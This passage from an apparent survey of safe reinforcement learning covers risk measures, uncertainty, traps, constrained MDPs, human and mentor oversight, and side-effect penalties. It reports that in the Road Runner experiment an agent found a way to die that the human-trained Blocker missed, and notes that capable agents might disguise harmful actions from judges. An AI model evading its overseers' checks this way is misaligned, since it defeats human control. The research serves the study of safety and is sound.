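The dual form has proved less useful for computing policies. Chow and colleagues proposed an algorithm that adds the current risk level to the state, and claimed that it finds the best CVaR policy for every starting level at once. In 2023, Hau and colleagues found a counterexample. Godbout and Durand showed that the problem isn't specific to this algorithm, because in some MDPs no single policy of this kind is best at every starting level. They recommend training a separate policy for each risk level.

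### Treating the two kinds of uncertainty separately

Whether an agent should avoid an uncertain action depends on what the agent could learn by taking it. The two kinds of uncertainty are usually separated because epistemic uncertainty can guide exploration, while aleatoric uncertainty matters for avoiding risk (*Estimating Risk and Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2019). Villalobos-Arias and colleagues point out that fixed obstacles are a purely epistemic danger, since an agent that knows where they are can avoid them. Fast repair also carries aleatoric risk, because an agent that knows the exact outage rate can still have an outage.

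Vlastelica, Blaes and colleagues (2023), in *Mind the Uncertainty*, built a planner called RAZER that treats the two separately. It trains several neural networks to predict the next state, each giving a mean and a variance. The average of the predicted variances measures aleatoric uncertainty, $\sigma_A$, and the disagreement between the networks measures epistemic uncertainty, $\sigma_E$. The planner looks for the sequence of actions that minimizes

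$$\text{expected cost} + w_A\sum_t \sigma_{A,t} - w_E\sum_t \sigma_{E,t} + w_S\sum_t \big[\,P(\text{unsafe state at } t) > \delta\,\big].$$

The second term penalizes noise, and the third rewards visits to unfamiliar states. The last term adds a large penalty whenever the probability of an unsafe state exceeds $\delta$. That probability includes both kinds of uncertainty, because either can lead to a fall. In one test environment, a robot can cross lava by three bridges. The shortest is exposed to random gusts of wind, another has no walls, and the longest has walls on both sides. Practice can make the bridge without walls safer. It cannot stop the wind, but the robot can avoid the wind by taking another bridge.

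An agent shouldn't always add a bonus for epistemic uncertainty. *Evolving Robustness–Exploration Trade-off in Online Reinforcement Learning via Quantile Bayesian Risk MDPs* (2026) uses one setting, a quantile, to switch between a bonus and a penalty. The agent has a probability distribution over possible models and evaluates each action at the chosen quantile of the resulting values. A high quantile favors unfamiliar actions, and a low one discourages them.

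A bonus has no purpose for exogenous events, so ExAVI has none. But a penalty for uncertainty about the storm rate can improve the network agent's decision, because the link reduces the loss if the agent has underestimated that rate. With fast repair, a bonus would at least give the agent information, though each trial risks a loss of 1,000. Neither a bonus nor a penalty helps with uncertainty about blackouts, because the agent can't learn about them faster or reduce the damage.

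Malekzadeh, Hou and Plataniotis (2024), in *A unified uncertainty-aware exploration*, report that adding the two uncertainties together leads to excessive risk-taking and unstable learning. Eriksson, Basu and colleagues (2021), in *SENTINEL*, instead apply one risk measure to the randomness within each model and another to the differences between models. They prove that adding the uncertainties is the special case in which the agent only averages over the models.

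Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty are also hard to measure separately. In *Robust-Ensemble Soft Actor-Critic (RE-SAC)*, Zhang, Zheng and Zhang (2026) tested a bus-control method designed to handle both. The term motivated by aleatoric uncertainty lowered the return in all three training runs of a controlled comparison. They also caution that disagreement between their networks may not reflect only epistemic uncertainty. Rare events add another difficulty, because networks trained on the same storm-free records may all predict that storms never happen.

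### Infra-Bayesian agents and the trap bandit

An ordinary Bayesian agent assigns a probability to every model it considers possible and averages over the models. Infra-Bayesianism, a theory developed by AI safety researchers, allows the agent to leave some of those probabilities unspecified. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) implements the theory for simple problems in which the state does not change.

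The agent's beliefs are a set $\Psi$ of evaluators. Each consists of a probability distribution $\mu$ over histories, a scale $\lambda$ and an offset $b$, and the agent judges a policy with return $f$ by the lowest evaluation in the set:

$$\underline{\mathbb{E}}_\Psi[f] = \min_{(\lambda\mu,\,b)\in\Psi} \big(\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_\mu[f] + b\big)$$

When the agent has reasonable grounds for assigning probabilities to two hypotheses, it averages their evaluators. Under Knightian uncertainty, where it has no such grounds, it keeps both evaluators in its set and judges each option by the lowest value that any evaluator in the set gives. If the set contains only one evaluator, the agent behaves exactly like a Bayesian agent.

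The offset $b$ keeps the agent's plans consistent. When an observation rules out some histories, the agent adds to $b$ the value those histories would have contributed, instead of discarding it. An evaluator that was pessimistic about those histories can therefore still be compared with one that was optimistic about them, and the agent doesn't abandon its original plan merely because it has learned which history it is in.

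In one experiment, Aryal and colleagues use a bandit, a problem in which the agent repeatedly chooses between options called arms. The first arm gives a reward of 1 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, the second with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8, and an unknown mechanism may change these probabilities at every step. The infra-Bayesian agent always picks the second arm, which guarantees an average reward of at least 0.4, even if the first arm has given more reward for a long time, because the mechanism might be adversarial. A Bayesian agent with a uniform prior would also pick the second arm, but with some other priors it would pick the first.

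In their trap bandit, one arm pays 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent must discover which is which. In a "safe" world, nothing else happens. In a "risky" world, the better-paying arm sometimes gives a reward of −1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent assigned ordinary probabilities to which arm was better, but none to whether the world was risky:

| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Runs with a catastrophe | Median regret |
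|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 99% risky | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 1% risky | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, prior of 1% risky | 1.5% | 0.4 |

A Bayesian agent with the wrong prior did nearly as badly when it explored by Thompson sampling, meeting a catastrophe in 64.5% of runs. Thompson sampling picks each action according to a model drawn at random from the agent's beliefs.

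The regret figures imply that each run had 100 pulls and that the trap had a 1% chance of going off at each pull. If the world is risky with probability $q$, the better-paying arm is worth $0.7 - 10q$ per pull on average, compared with 0.3 for the other, so it is the better choice only if $q$ is below 4%. A Bayesian agent that gave the risky world a probability of 5% would have avoided the better-paying arm once it had identified which arm that was. The 65% catastrophe rate is therefore evidence against a badly overconfident prior, and a moderately cautious one could have prevented most of the damage. In the mostly safe worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent gave up about 30 points per run on average, even after allowing for the catastrophes it avoided.

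The catastrophe in this experiment depends on which arm the agent pulls. If the loss of 1,000 had the same 1% probability for either arm, the worst-case values would be −9.3 and −9.7. The infra-Bayesian agent would then choose the arm with the higher reward, as the Bayesian agent does, and caution about the risky world would not affect its choice.

### When every action has the same worst case

Maximin can fail to distinguish between any of the agent's options if an exogenous disaster would make their outcomes equally bad. Suppose a collapse of the power grid would bankrupt the network operator, leaving the same total loss whatever the agent had chosen. If the set of possible models includes one in which the collapse is certain, all four combinations of link and repair have the same worst case, so maximin ranks them equally.

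*Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Abate, Badings and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example of such a tie. An agent earns rewards only in the second of two states. From the first state, one action reaches the second with probability $\xi$ and the other with probability $2\xi$, where $\xi$ can be anything from 0 to 0.5. In the worst case, $\xi$ is zero and the agent never earns anything, so every policy is optimal under maximin. But for every other value of $\xi$, the action with probability $2\xi$ is better.

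They propose choosing a maximin policy that no other policy dominates. One policy dominates another if it does at least as well under every model in the set and better under at least one. They prove that an undominated maximin policy always exists when the set is s-rectangular, and their algorithm adds little computation to solving the robust MDP.

This settles the small example but not the choice of link. If the storm rate could be anything from zero to 1 in 1,000, renting the link is better at high rates and worse at low ones, so neither choice dominates. The tie can be broken by recognizing that the collapse is exogenous. If its probability is at most $q$, the total loss is $L$, and a policy's worst-case return without a collapse is $w(\pi)$, then its overall worst case is

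$$-qL + (1-q)\,w(\pi).$$

For any $q$ below 1, this ranks the policies in the same order as $w(\pi)$. The agent therefore doesn't need a good estimate of the probability of a collapse, as long as it knows a collapse isn't certain.

The agent can also minimize its largest possible regret instead of its largest possible loss. When the grid collapses, no action would have done better, so every action has zero regret and the collapse no longer affects the choice. But this rule can also change choices that maximin had already settled. If the storm rate could be anywhere from zero to 1 in 1,000, the largest regret with the link is 0.5 a day, which occurs if storms never come, and the largest regret without it is 0.4, which occurs at the highest storm rate. The agent would therefore give up the link, whereas maximin would keep it if the grid collapse were left out.

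### Rare disasters in an unchanging environment

All these methods assume that the set of models includes the disaster. *A Black Swan Hypothesis* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2024) studies agents that believe a disaster to be impossible. A "black swan" is a rare, extreme event that nobody expected. Lee and colleagues argue that these events, often blamed on a changing environment, can also occur in an unchanging one when people misjudge how likely an event is and how bad it would be.

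They represent misjudgment by two distortion functions taken from prospect theory, a psychological theory of how people make risky choices. One turns the true reward $R$ into a perceived reward $u(R)$, and the other distorts probabilities. A state and action form a black swan if

$$R(s,a) - u(R(s,a)) < -C \quad\text{and}\quad 0 < P^\pi(s,a) < \varepsilon,$$

while the perceived probability is zero. Here $P^\pi(s,a)$ is the discounted frequency with which policy $\pi$ reaches that state and takes that action, $C$ is large and $\varepsilon$ is small. The agent therefore underestimates the loss by a wide margin and believes that it cannot happen.

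Lee and colleagues prove that more data won't correct the agent's estimates if the agent sees that data through the same distortions. Under certain conditions, the gap between the perceived and true value of a policy has a lower bound, which grows with the distortion of the rewards and the probability of the black swans. They also show that distorted probabilities can change which policy looks best in a problem with three states and two steps. In a one-step problem, the best action stays the same because each action has a single known reward, so there is no probability to misjudge.

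The basic claim is sound and doesn't depend on irrationality. An agent that estimates the storm rate as zero after 1,000 quiet days makes the same mistake in an unchanging environment, although more data would eventually correct it. The case that human misperception causes such disasters is weaker. Under the definition, people must treat a rare loss as impossible. But in the paper's own insurance example, most people pay 15 to avoid a 1% chance of losing 1,000, so they give the rare loss more weight than its expected cost of 10.

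Lee and colleagues' main historical example is the bankruptcy of Lehman Brothers, which they attribute to a change in investors' perceptions over 72 hours while the bank itself stayed the same. But investors are part of a bank's environment, so it is hard to call that environment unchanging when their behavior suddenly changes. The classification is also very broad, because Lee and colleagues show that any black swan in a changing environment belongs to their class if one looks at a short enough period.

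The bound on the value gap also doesn't measure how much the agent loses by choosing badly. Suppose an agent knows the true probabilities of two of the network's disasters but believes the third to be impossible:

| Disaster believed impossible | Error in the value of the chosen policy, per day | Loss from a worse choice, per day |
|---|---|---|
| Blackout | 1.0 | 0 |
| Storm | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Outage after fast repair | 1.0 | 0.5 |

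An agent that ignores blackouts still chooses the best policy, though its operator will set aside too little money. Ignoring storms leads the agent to give up the link, and ignoring outages leads it to use fast repair. The definition does not distinguish between these three disasters because it depends on how often a policy reaches a state and action, not on whether another policy would reach them less often. *Position* (2025), a later paper on AI safety, defines a black swan as a large gap between a policy's value in the agent's model and its value in the real world, and has the same limitation. By that measure, correcting the blackout estimate is as urgent as correcting the outage estimate, although only correcting the outage estimate would change what the agent does.

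## Learning without causing an irreversible mistake

In the network example, an agent collects data about storms whatever it does, but to learn how dangerous fast repair is, it must either use fast repair or get outside information. Learning by experience is expensive, since an outage costs 1,000, but the agent can continue because the next day starts as usual. If an outage permanently destroyed the network, an agent learning by experience would discover the danger too late to avoid it.

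### Traps

Under most guarantees in reinforcement learning, regret grows more slowly than the number of steps $T$, for example in proportion to $\sqrt{T}$, so the average regret per step shrinks towards zero. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) defines a trap as a state that makes such slow growth impossible once the agent enters it, because regret then grows at least in proportion to $T$.

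If the environment may contain traps and the agent has no information about where they are, no algorithm can guarantee regret that grows more slowly than the number of steps. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) shows this with the "Heaven or Hell" problem. The agent starts by choosing between a left and a right action. One leads to Heaven, where the reward is 1 at every later step, and the other leads to Hell, where it is always 0. The agent can never leave either state. Suppose it chooses the left action with probability $p$. Over $T$ later steps, its expected regret is $(1-p)T$ if the left action leads to Heaven and $pT$ if the right one does. The larger of these is at least $T/2$, whatever $p$ is.

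Researchers usually avoid the problem by assuming that every mistake is recoverable. Some assume the agent can get from any state to any other, and others return it to the starting state after each episode. A less obvious way to avoid the problem is to compare the agent with the best policy from the states the agent itself has reached. An agent in Hell then has no further regret, because no action there would do better. Kosoy points out that algorithms with low regret across a wide enough range of environments eventually enter every trap they encounter.

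A disaster is a trap in Kosoy's sense only if the agent could have avoided it, because an unavoidable disaster, such as a collapse of the power grid, adds nothing to the agent's regret.

### Limits on expected cost

One way to give an agent outside information is to set a limit on some kind of harm. A constrained MDP has a cost function $c$ alongside the reward, and the agent solves

$$\max_\pi J_r(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi) \le d,$$

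where $J_r$ and $J_c$ are the expected total reward and cost of policy $\pi$, and $d$ is the limit. There can be several costs, each with its own limit. Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, describe two standard ways to solve the problem.

When the transition probabilities are known and the problem is small, linear programming solves it exactly. The unknowns are the discounted shares of time the agent spends on each state-action pair. Expected reward and expected cost are weighted sums of these shares, so the objective and the cost limits are linear.

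The other method charges the agent a price $\lambda$ for each unit of cost. The agent maximizes $J_r(\pi) - \lambda J_c(\pi)$ like an ordinary reward, and the algorithm adjusts the price after each round:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda + \eta\,(J_c(\pi) - d)\big)$$

Here $\eta$ is a step size. The penalty weight rises while the agent exceeds the limit and falls while the agent stays below it. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), the dominant method in practice combines this penalty with PPO.

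Suppose the network's operator leaves outage losses out of the reward and instead limits outages to an average of 4 in 10,000 days. Fast repair gains 0.5 a day and causes 10 outages in 10,000 days, so the best policy uses it on a random 40% of days. The correct penalty is 500 per outage, because the expected penalty for a day of fast repair then equals the gain. An agent that starts with a penalty of zero will use fast repair every day until the penalty passes 500, and will exceed the limit throughout that time. If the operator also counted blackouts towards the limit, no policy could satisfy it, because blackouts alone occur on 10 days in 10,000.

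Many theoretical guarantees allow such violations during learning and bound only their total. *Primal-Dual Representation Learning for Low-Rank Constrained MDPs* (2026) notes that such bounds do not imply safety in each episode. If good episodes offset bad ones in this total, it can be zero even while the agent keeps exceeding the limit in some episodes.

To stay within the limit from the start, the agent generally needs to know a policy that satisfies it with room to spare. *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that it is not enough for such a policy to exist. Zuo and Stradi (2026), in *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints*, study a rule that mixes the known policy with untested ones. If the known policy costs at most $b$ and a pessimistic estimate for the new policy is $w > d$, the agent uses the known policy with probability

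$$\frac{w - d}{w - b}$$

and the new one otherwise. The expected cost then stays within the limit as long as the estimates hold.

Ordinary repair never causes an outage, so $b = 0$ in the network. Before the agent has tried fast repair, the most pessimistic estimate is that it causes an outage every time, and the rule allows it on 4 days in 10,000. Each day of fast repair without an outage lowers the estimate, so the rule allows fast repair slightly more often. If the agent uses a 95% upper bound as its estimate, it will need about 130 years to collect 1,000 days of fast repair, even if no outage happens.

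The agent can explore only because the limit on outages is above zero. If the limit were zero, the agent would choose ordinary repair every day. A "hard" constraint of this kind therefore still permits a small probability of catastrophe.

Zuo and Stradi also calculate how much a narrow safety margin slows learning. Let $m$ be the known policy's margin below the limit and $M$ the largest margin that any policy achieves. Their algorithm first looks for a policy with a large margin, mixing it with the known one to stay safe, and then uses it as the new fallback. Its regret grows as

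$$\frac{\sqrt{T}}{M} + \frac{1}{mM},$$

apart from logarithms and factors such as the number of states. They prove that no safe algorithm can improve on this dependence. Halving the initial margin doubles the second term, but that term doesn't grow with time.

A limit can also apply to every step. *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints* (Zuo, Stradi and colleagues, 2026) counts an action as safe only if its own cost is within the limit and every state it might lead to has a safe action. Working backwards from the last step identifies the safe actions and rules out those that are within the limit themselves but might lead to a state with no safe action. The paper's algorithm starts without a known safe policy, so it has to allow some violations while it learns.

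This definition doesn't account for how likely a bad state is, or whether the agent could have avoided it. If a blackout could happen at any time and leave the agent with no safe action, every earlier action would count as unsafe. The constraint would be useful only if the designer excluded blackouts from it.

### A human who blocks dangerous actions

A person can watch the agent and intervene instead of writing down a limit. *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) tested this with agents learning three Atari games. For about four and a half hours, a researcher watched every frame, replaced any catastrophic action with a safe one, and penalized the agent for attempting it. The team then trained a neural network, the "Blocker", to imitate the researcher's decisions and take over.

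Losing a life in an Atari game harms nobody, so the researchers chose certain events to treat as catastrophic. The agent must not move its paddle close to the bottom of the screen in Pong, shoot its own barriers in Space Invaders, or lose a life on the first level of Road Runner. The overseer could prevent each of these events at the last moment.

The agents learned Pong and Space Invaders without any catastrophes. In Road Runner, the Blocker reduced deaths from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame but could not eliminate them. Dying at the right moment let the agent replay the first level and score more points there, so it had an incentive to find ways to die that the Blocker would miss. With an early version of the Blocker, the agent found one after 16 million frames by waiting in the top right corner of the screen for its pursuer. Correcting mistakes in the Blocker's training labels then cut the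 death rate by a factor of 20.

For comparison, the researchers trained agents that received penalties for catastrophes but had nobody blocking their actions. These agents never stopped causing catastrophes. In Pong, the penalty was larger than anything the agent could win, but the agent kept forgetting to avoid catastrophes as it learned other things. Its probability of choosing a catastrophic action varied between one in a billion and three in ten, even after it had mastered the game.

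Human time was the main obstacle to using the method more widely. In Pong, the researcher took 0.8 seconds to judge each observation, 1 in 166 observations was catastrophic, and the Blocker needed 120 catastrophic examples. That comes to about 4.4 hours. After the agent had learned to avoid the danger, only about 1 observation in 100,000 was catastrophic, and collecting 120 examples at that rate would have taken 110 days.

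The method also requires an overseer who can recognize the danger. In the network, a day of fast repair that ends in an outage may look the same beforehand as one that doesn't, so an overseer could prevent the outage only by already knowing that fast repair is risky.

### Asking a mentor

An agent could instead work alone and ask for help when it needs to. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, study an agent that sees an input $x_t$ at each step and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do. Let $\mu_t(x_t, a)$ be the probability that action $a$ avoids a catastrophe at that step. The chance of surviving the whole run is the product of these probabilities, and regret is the mentor's chance minus the agent's:

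$$R_T = \prod_{t=1}^T \mu_t(x_t, \pi^m(x_t)) - \prod_{t=1}^T \mu_t(x_t, a_t)$$

Here $\pi^m$ is the mentor's policy. The agent never observes the probabilities and learns only from the mentor's answers. The aim is for total regret to approach zero as the planned run gets longer, while the agent asks the mentor on a shrinking share of steps.

To learn from an answer, the agent must be able to apply it to similar inputs. Plaut, Zhu and Russell assume that if the agent faces input $x$ but uses the mentor's answer for another input $x'$, the probability of avoiding catastrophe is at most $L\lVert x - x'\rVert$ lower than with the mentor's answer for $x$, where $L$ is a constant. For example, advice on repairing a cable at −5 °C should be almost as safe at −6 °C.

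Even with this assumption, avoiding catastrophe is impossible in general. The proof divides the range of inputs into many small sections, each with its own correct action, so an answer in one section gives no information about the others. The risk from a wrong action is zero at the edges of a section and rises towards the middle as fast as the assumption allows. If the number of sections is much larger than the number of questions but much smaller than $T$, the agent has to guess in most sections, and the small risks from wrong guesses add up.

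Suppose there are a million steps, 10,000 sections and 1,000 questions, with $L = 1$ and inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1. At least nine-tenths of the sections receive no answer, and the agent guesses wrong there about half the time. Each wrong guess has, on average, a 1 in 40,000 chance of causing a catastrophe. The agent's chance of surviving the whole run is about 1 in 77,000, while the mentor would certainly survive.

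The agent can do much better if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn. The algorithm has two parts:

1. It assigns weights to candidate policies, occasionally asks the mentor at random, and lowers the weights of policies that disagree with the answer. This limits the number of mistakes.
2. It asks for help whenever the current input is too far from every stored example in which the mentor chose the proposed action. This limits the danger of each mistake.

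For inputs with $n$ dimensions, regret shrinks roughly as $T^{-1/(2n+1)}$, and the number of questions grows roughly as $T^{(4n+1)/(4n+2)}$. These rates hold under a standard simplicity condition (finite Littlestone dimension), or under a weaker one (finite VC dimension) if the inputs are not too concentrated.

An unavoidable catastrophe can make this guarantee look better than it is. Suppose that each day there is a 1 in 1,000 chance of a blackout that permanently destroys the network. Even a perfect mentor would have only a 2.6% chance of keeping it running for ten years, so the agent's regret could not exceed 2.6%, even if it ignored the mentor completely. Subtracting the logarithms of the mentor's and the agent's survival probabilities fixes this, because the chance of surviving blackouts is a factor in both and cancels. One of the measures in the 2025 work takes this form.

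### From avoiding catastrophe to earning reward

Because survival alone would be a poor goal for most agents, the 2025 extension covers MDPs in which the agent also earns reward, some changes are permanent, and nobody resets the environment. These MDPs can have infinitely many states. Regret compares the agent's total reward with what the mentor would earn in a separate run from the same start, so it keeps growing if the agent is in Hell while the mentor is in Heaven.

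Plaut and colleagues prove that a general method for avoiding catastrophe is enough to achieve low regret here. The argument, without constants and logarithms, goes as follows. An agent that asks about $k$ questions at random makes roughly $T/k$ mistakes. If it also asks whenever an input is further than $\epsilon$ from the relevant examples, each mistake changes the probabilities of the next state by at most about $L\epsilon$. Such a change can cost at most 1 per step for the rest of the run. The total loss is therefore at most about

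$$T \times \epsilon \times \frac{T}{k} = T^{\frac{2n+1}{2n+2}}$$

for $\epsilon = T^{-1/(n+1)}$ and $k = T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$. The number of questions grows at the same rate. Both become a vanishing share of $T$, but very slowly in high dimensions. For a million steps, the expression is about 3% of $T$ in one dimension and 53% in ten.

The algorithm must be given the class of possible mentor policies and must measure perfectly how far a new state is from earlier ones. It also takes a lot of computation, and Plaut and colleagues say it is not ready for practical use. The mentor's judgment also limits the guarantee. If the mentor considers fast repair harmless, the agent will learn to use it.

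Kosoy's earlier method, delegative reinforcement learning, can surpass its advisor. The agent starts with finitely many hypotheses about the environment and the advisor. The advisor must never enter a trap and must have at least a small probability of choosing the best action, but may otherwise perform poorly. The agent uses a form of Thompson sampling, following the best policy for one randomly drawn hypothesis at a time. Before each action, it checks whether the advisor might take that action under every hypothesis it still considers plausible. If so, the action is safe and the agent takes it. Otherwise, the agent lets the advisor act.

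As the discount factor $\gamma$ approaches 1, regret as a share of the highest possible return shrinks as $(1-\gamma)^{1/4}$, and the number of delegations grows as $(1-\gamma)^{-1/4}$. The agent needs little help in the long run because it learns which actions are safe by watching the advisor. The true environment has to be on the finite list of hypotheses, which is a serious restriction.

A designer who can't provide a mentor may still have a rough idea of which inputs are dangerous. *Online Learning 2*, which describes an idea of Jessica Taylor's, gives the agent an exploration phase where catastrophes do no harm, because they are simulated or because people only evaluate the proposed actions. The agent practices on inputs that the designer suspects are dangerous. The number of trials it needs depends on how good the designer's guess is, not on how small a risk the designer will tolerate.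 The guess must give some weight to the dangerous inputs for every policy under consideration, which the post calls very difficult to ensure.

### Choosing not to act

An agent without a mentor may still have the option of doing nothing. In *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2026), the agent sees an input $x$ with $n$ dimensions and either abstains, for a reward of 0, or commits to an existing policy. The expected reward for committing is at most 1, but the possible loss has no limit. The policy is known to work at the origin, and the expected reward changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance, so distance from the origin measures how unfamiliar an input is. When the agent abstains, it does not learn what would have happened if it had committed.

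Liaw and Plaut prove that an agent needs caution, and also that caution is not always enough. For the need for caution, suppose the inputs have such heavy tails that their average distance from the origin is infinite, and committing pays $1 - L\lVert x\rVert$. An agent that always commits on the first round has an expected regret of at least

$$L\,\mathbb{E}\lVert x\rVert - 1 = \infty.$$

Many standard bandit algorithms begin by trying every action once, and would fail in this way.

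Caution cannot always keep regret low. Suppose every input is at distance $T$ from the origin, and a fair coin flip determines whether committing always pays 1 or always pays $1 - LT$. The agent learns nothing about the outcome of the flip until it commits. If it ever commits, it loses $LT - 1$ with probability one half. If it never commits, it misses a total reward of $T$ with probability one half. Its average regret grows in proportion to $T$ either way, so no algorithm can guarantee slower growth.

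Between these extremes, a cautious agent can learn. The algorithm works as follows:

1. It draws a "trusted region" of radius $\ln T$ around the origin and always abstains outside it.
2. It divides the region into small cubes with sides of length $T^{-1/(n+2)}$.
3. It commits in each cube until even an optimistic estimate of the reward there is negative, and then abstains in that cube permanently.

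Mistakes inside the region can be bad, but the limited radius keeps them from being catastrophic. Apart from constants, the bound on regret is

$$T^{\frac{n+1}{n+2}}(\ln T)^{n+1} + T\,P(\lVert x\rVert \ge \ln T).$$

The first term is the loss from learning in the trusted region, and it grows rapidly with the number of dimensions. For a million rounds, the region contains about 2,800 cubes in one dimension, 600,000 in two and 44 million in three. In three dimensions, the agent could visit only a small fraction of the cubes.

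Liaw and Plaut call the second term the price of caution. The agent abstains on unfamiliar inputs even if committing would have earned a high reward. If the share of inputs beyond distance $r$ falls as $1/r$, about 7% of the inputs in a million-round run lie outside the region, and the agent gives up as much as 1 in reward on each. Constrained agents lose reward in a similar way when they keep using their fallback policy, and so did the cautious agent in the trap bandit when most worlds were safe.

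### When waiting is also dangerous

All these methods need a safe fallback, such as a known policy, a person who steps in or the option of doing nothing. An approaching hazard that the agent did not cause can leave it without one.

Suppose a storm would permanently destroy the network unless the agent installs a new kind of protection. The chance of a storm is still 1 in 1,000 per day. If the agent installs the protection today by an untested method, it has a 1% chance of wrecking the network in the process. It could instead ask for help and wait for an expert who knows a safe method. Waiting 30 days carries a 3% risk of a storm, so acting at once is safer. Asking for help is safer only if the expert arrives within about ten days.

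A rule against any action that might cause a catastrophe would make the agent wait, and would triple the risk to the network.

*Catastrophe Mitigation Using DRL* extends delegative reinforcement learning to environments with dangerous states, where a catastrophe may strike at any time. It distinguishes these from safe states and corrupt ones. The original version would require the advisor to remove such a danger optimally, because every delay risks a permanent loss. The extension requires the advisor to act optimally only once the danger has passed. Before that, the advisor may lose some long-term value through delay.

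The resulting bound on regret depends on the discount factor, the rate of catastrophes and the time the best policy needs to remove the danger. In some limiting cases, the agent removes the danger with probability close to 1, while the advisor alone would fail with probability close to 1 because it spends too long trying things out, with some risk of catastrophe at every step. The agent can learn from a few of these attempts and then act much faster.

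An exogenous hazard that the agent cannot reduce also affects how cautious it should be. Suppose either a blackout or an outage would end the network's life, and the network earns 10 a day with ordinary repair or 10.5 with fast repair. If the daily probabilities are $q$ for a blackout and $p$ for an outage after fast repair, the expected lifetime earnings are about

$$\frac{10}{q} \ \text{ with ordinary repair} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{10.5}{q+p} \ \text{ with fast repair.}$$

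Fast repair is better if $p$ is less than a twentieth of $q$. If the blackout rate is 1 in 1,000, the agent should accept an outage risk of up to 1 in 20,000 a day. If the rate is 1 in 10,000, it should accept only up to 1 in 200,000, because an outage loses more when the network would otherwise be likely to last longer. The probability of a permanent blackout therefore affects the choice of repair method, whereas the probability of a blackout with a fixed penalty of 1,000 does not.

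## Judging an agent by what it caused

Suppose the network's operator again leaves failure losses out of the agent's reward, but limits all network failures instead of outages alone. If we ignore storms, a failure is either a blackout or an outage after fast repair. As noted earlier, no policy can meet a limit stricter than the blackout rate, such as one failure in 2,000 days when blackouts alone occur once in 1,000. If the limit is one in 500, the agent can use fast repair every day, because blackouts account for only half of the permitted failures and outages can make up the rest.

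The stricter limit also disrupts learning, because the penalty that constrained agents usually learn from would rise forever, and the agent would eventually give up any amount of reward for the slightest reduction in failures. Under the looser limit, the risk the agent may take depends on how reliable the power grid is. If the grid company cut blackouts to one in 10,000 days, the agent could switch to a repair method nearly twice as dangerous and still comply.

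The operator can avoid both problems by limiting the probability that the agent adds:

$$P(\text{failure} \mid \pi) - P(\text{failure} \mid \pi_0) \le \delta$$

Here $\pi$ is the agent's policy and $\pi_0$ is a reference policy, such as always using ordinary repair. If $\delta$ is 1 in 2,000, the agent may use fast repair on about half of all days, whether blackouts come once in 1,000 days or once in 10,000.

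This limit has a loophole because it compares totals. An agent that installed a generator and prevented every blackout could then cause an outage once in 1,000 days without adding to the total. To rule out such trades, the operator could count only the days on which the network fails but would have kept running under the reference policy. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (2024) applies a similar rule to software that helps experts make predictions. It counts harm only when an expert makes a mistake with the software that the same expert would not have made alone, and it keeps the expected harm below a limit that the user chooses.

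### Judging the decision instead of the result

Another approach, proposed by AI safety researchers, is to judge the agent's decisions. Each run produces a transcript of what the agent observed and did. A judge marks the transcript as catastrophic only if it meets two conditions:

1. The agent made a catastrophically bad decision.
2. The observations were plausible enough that people could fairly expect the agent to handle them.

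A blackout doesn't meet the first condition, however much it costs. A day of fast repair could meet both even if no outage followed, because avoiding an outage by luck doesn't make the decision any better. The judge still has to determine how much outage risk makes a decision catastrophically bad.

The judge can examine any transcript during training, including invented ones, but has no time to step in once the agent is acting for real. In principle, developers could search every possible environment before each real run. Whenever they found one that led the agent to a catastrophic decision, they would add the resulting transcript to the training data with a reward of −1 and search again. This process eventually ends if the agent learns well, but the search would take far too long. With ten possible observations at each of 20 steps, there are $10^{20}$ sequences to check.

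Adversarial training replaces the search with a second learning program, the adversary, which plays the part of the environment:

1. The adversary picks the observations and tries to draw the agent into a catastrophic decision.
2. If it succeeds, the agent receives −1 and the adversary +1, and the count of games starts again from zero.
3. If it fails, the adversary receives −1.
4. After a set number of games in a row without a catastrophe, the agent goes on to its next real run.

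The adversary can ignore how often storms really occur and put one in every game. Unlike importance sampling, this needs no weights, because the aim is to find out whether the agent can make a catastrophic decision at all, not how often it would. But many games without a catastrophic decision prove little if the adversary is too weak to find the dangerous situation.

The scheme assumes that some policy avoids catastrophe whatever the environment does. That assumption fails if the judge looks only at results, because the adversary could then cause a blackout in every game. The agent would receive −1 whatever it did, learn nothing about repairs and never reach a real run. So the scheme needs either a limit on what the environment can do or a judge who considers the agent's actions.

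A judge of actions can presumably condemn only decisions whose danger someone could have foreseen. This standard is weaker than requiring the agent never to let a catastrophe happen, but an agent held to the stronger standard would have reason to devote most of its resources to predicting and preventing catastrophes, and would neglect its task. The judge must also understand what the agent is doing. A person may be able to judge a simple agent, but a more capable one could take harmful actions that look innocent, so the judge might need help from AI.

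### Penalties for side effects

Side-effect penalties try to do without a judge by discouraging unnecessary changes to the world, such as a robot breaking a vase that stands in its way. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, give the agent a total reward of

$$r(s_t, a_t) - \beta\, d(s_{t+1};\, s'_{t+1}).$$

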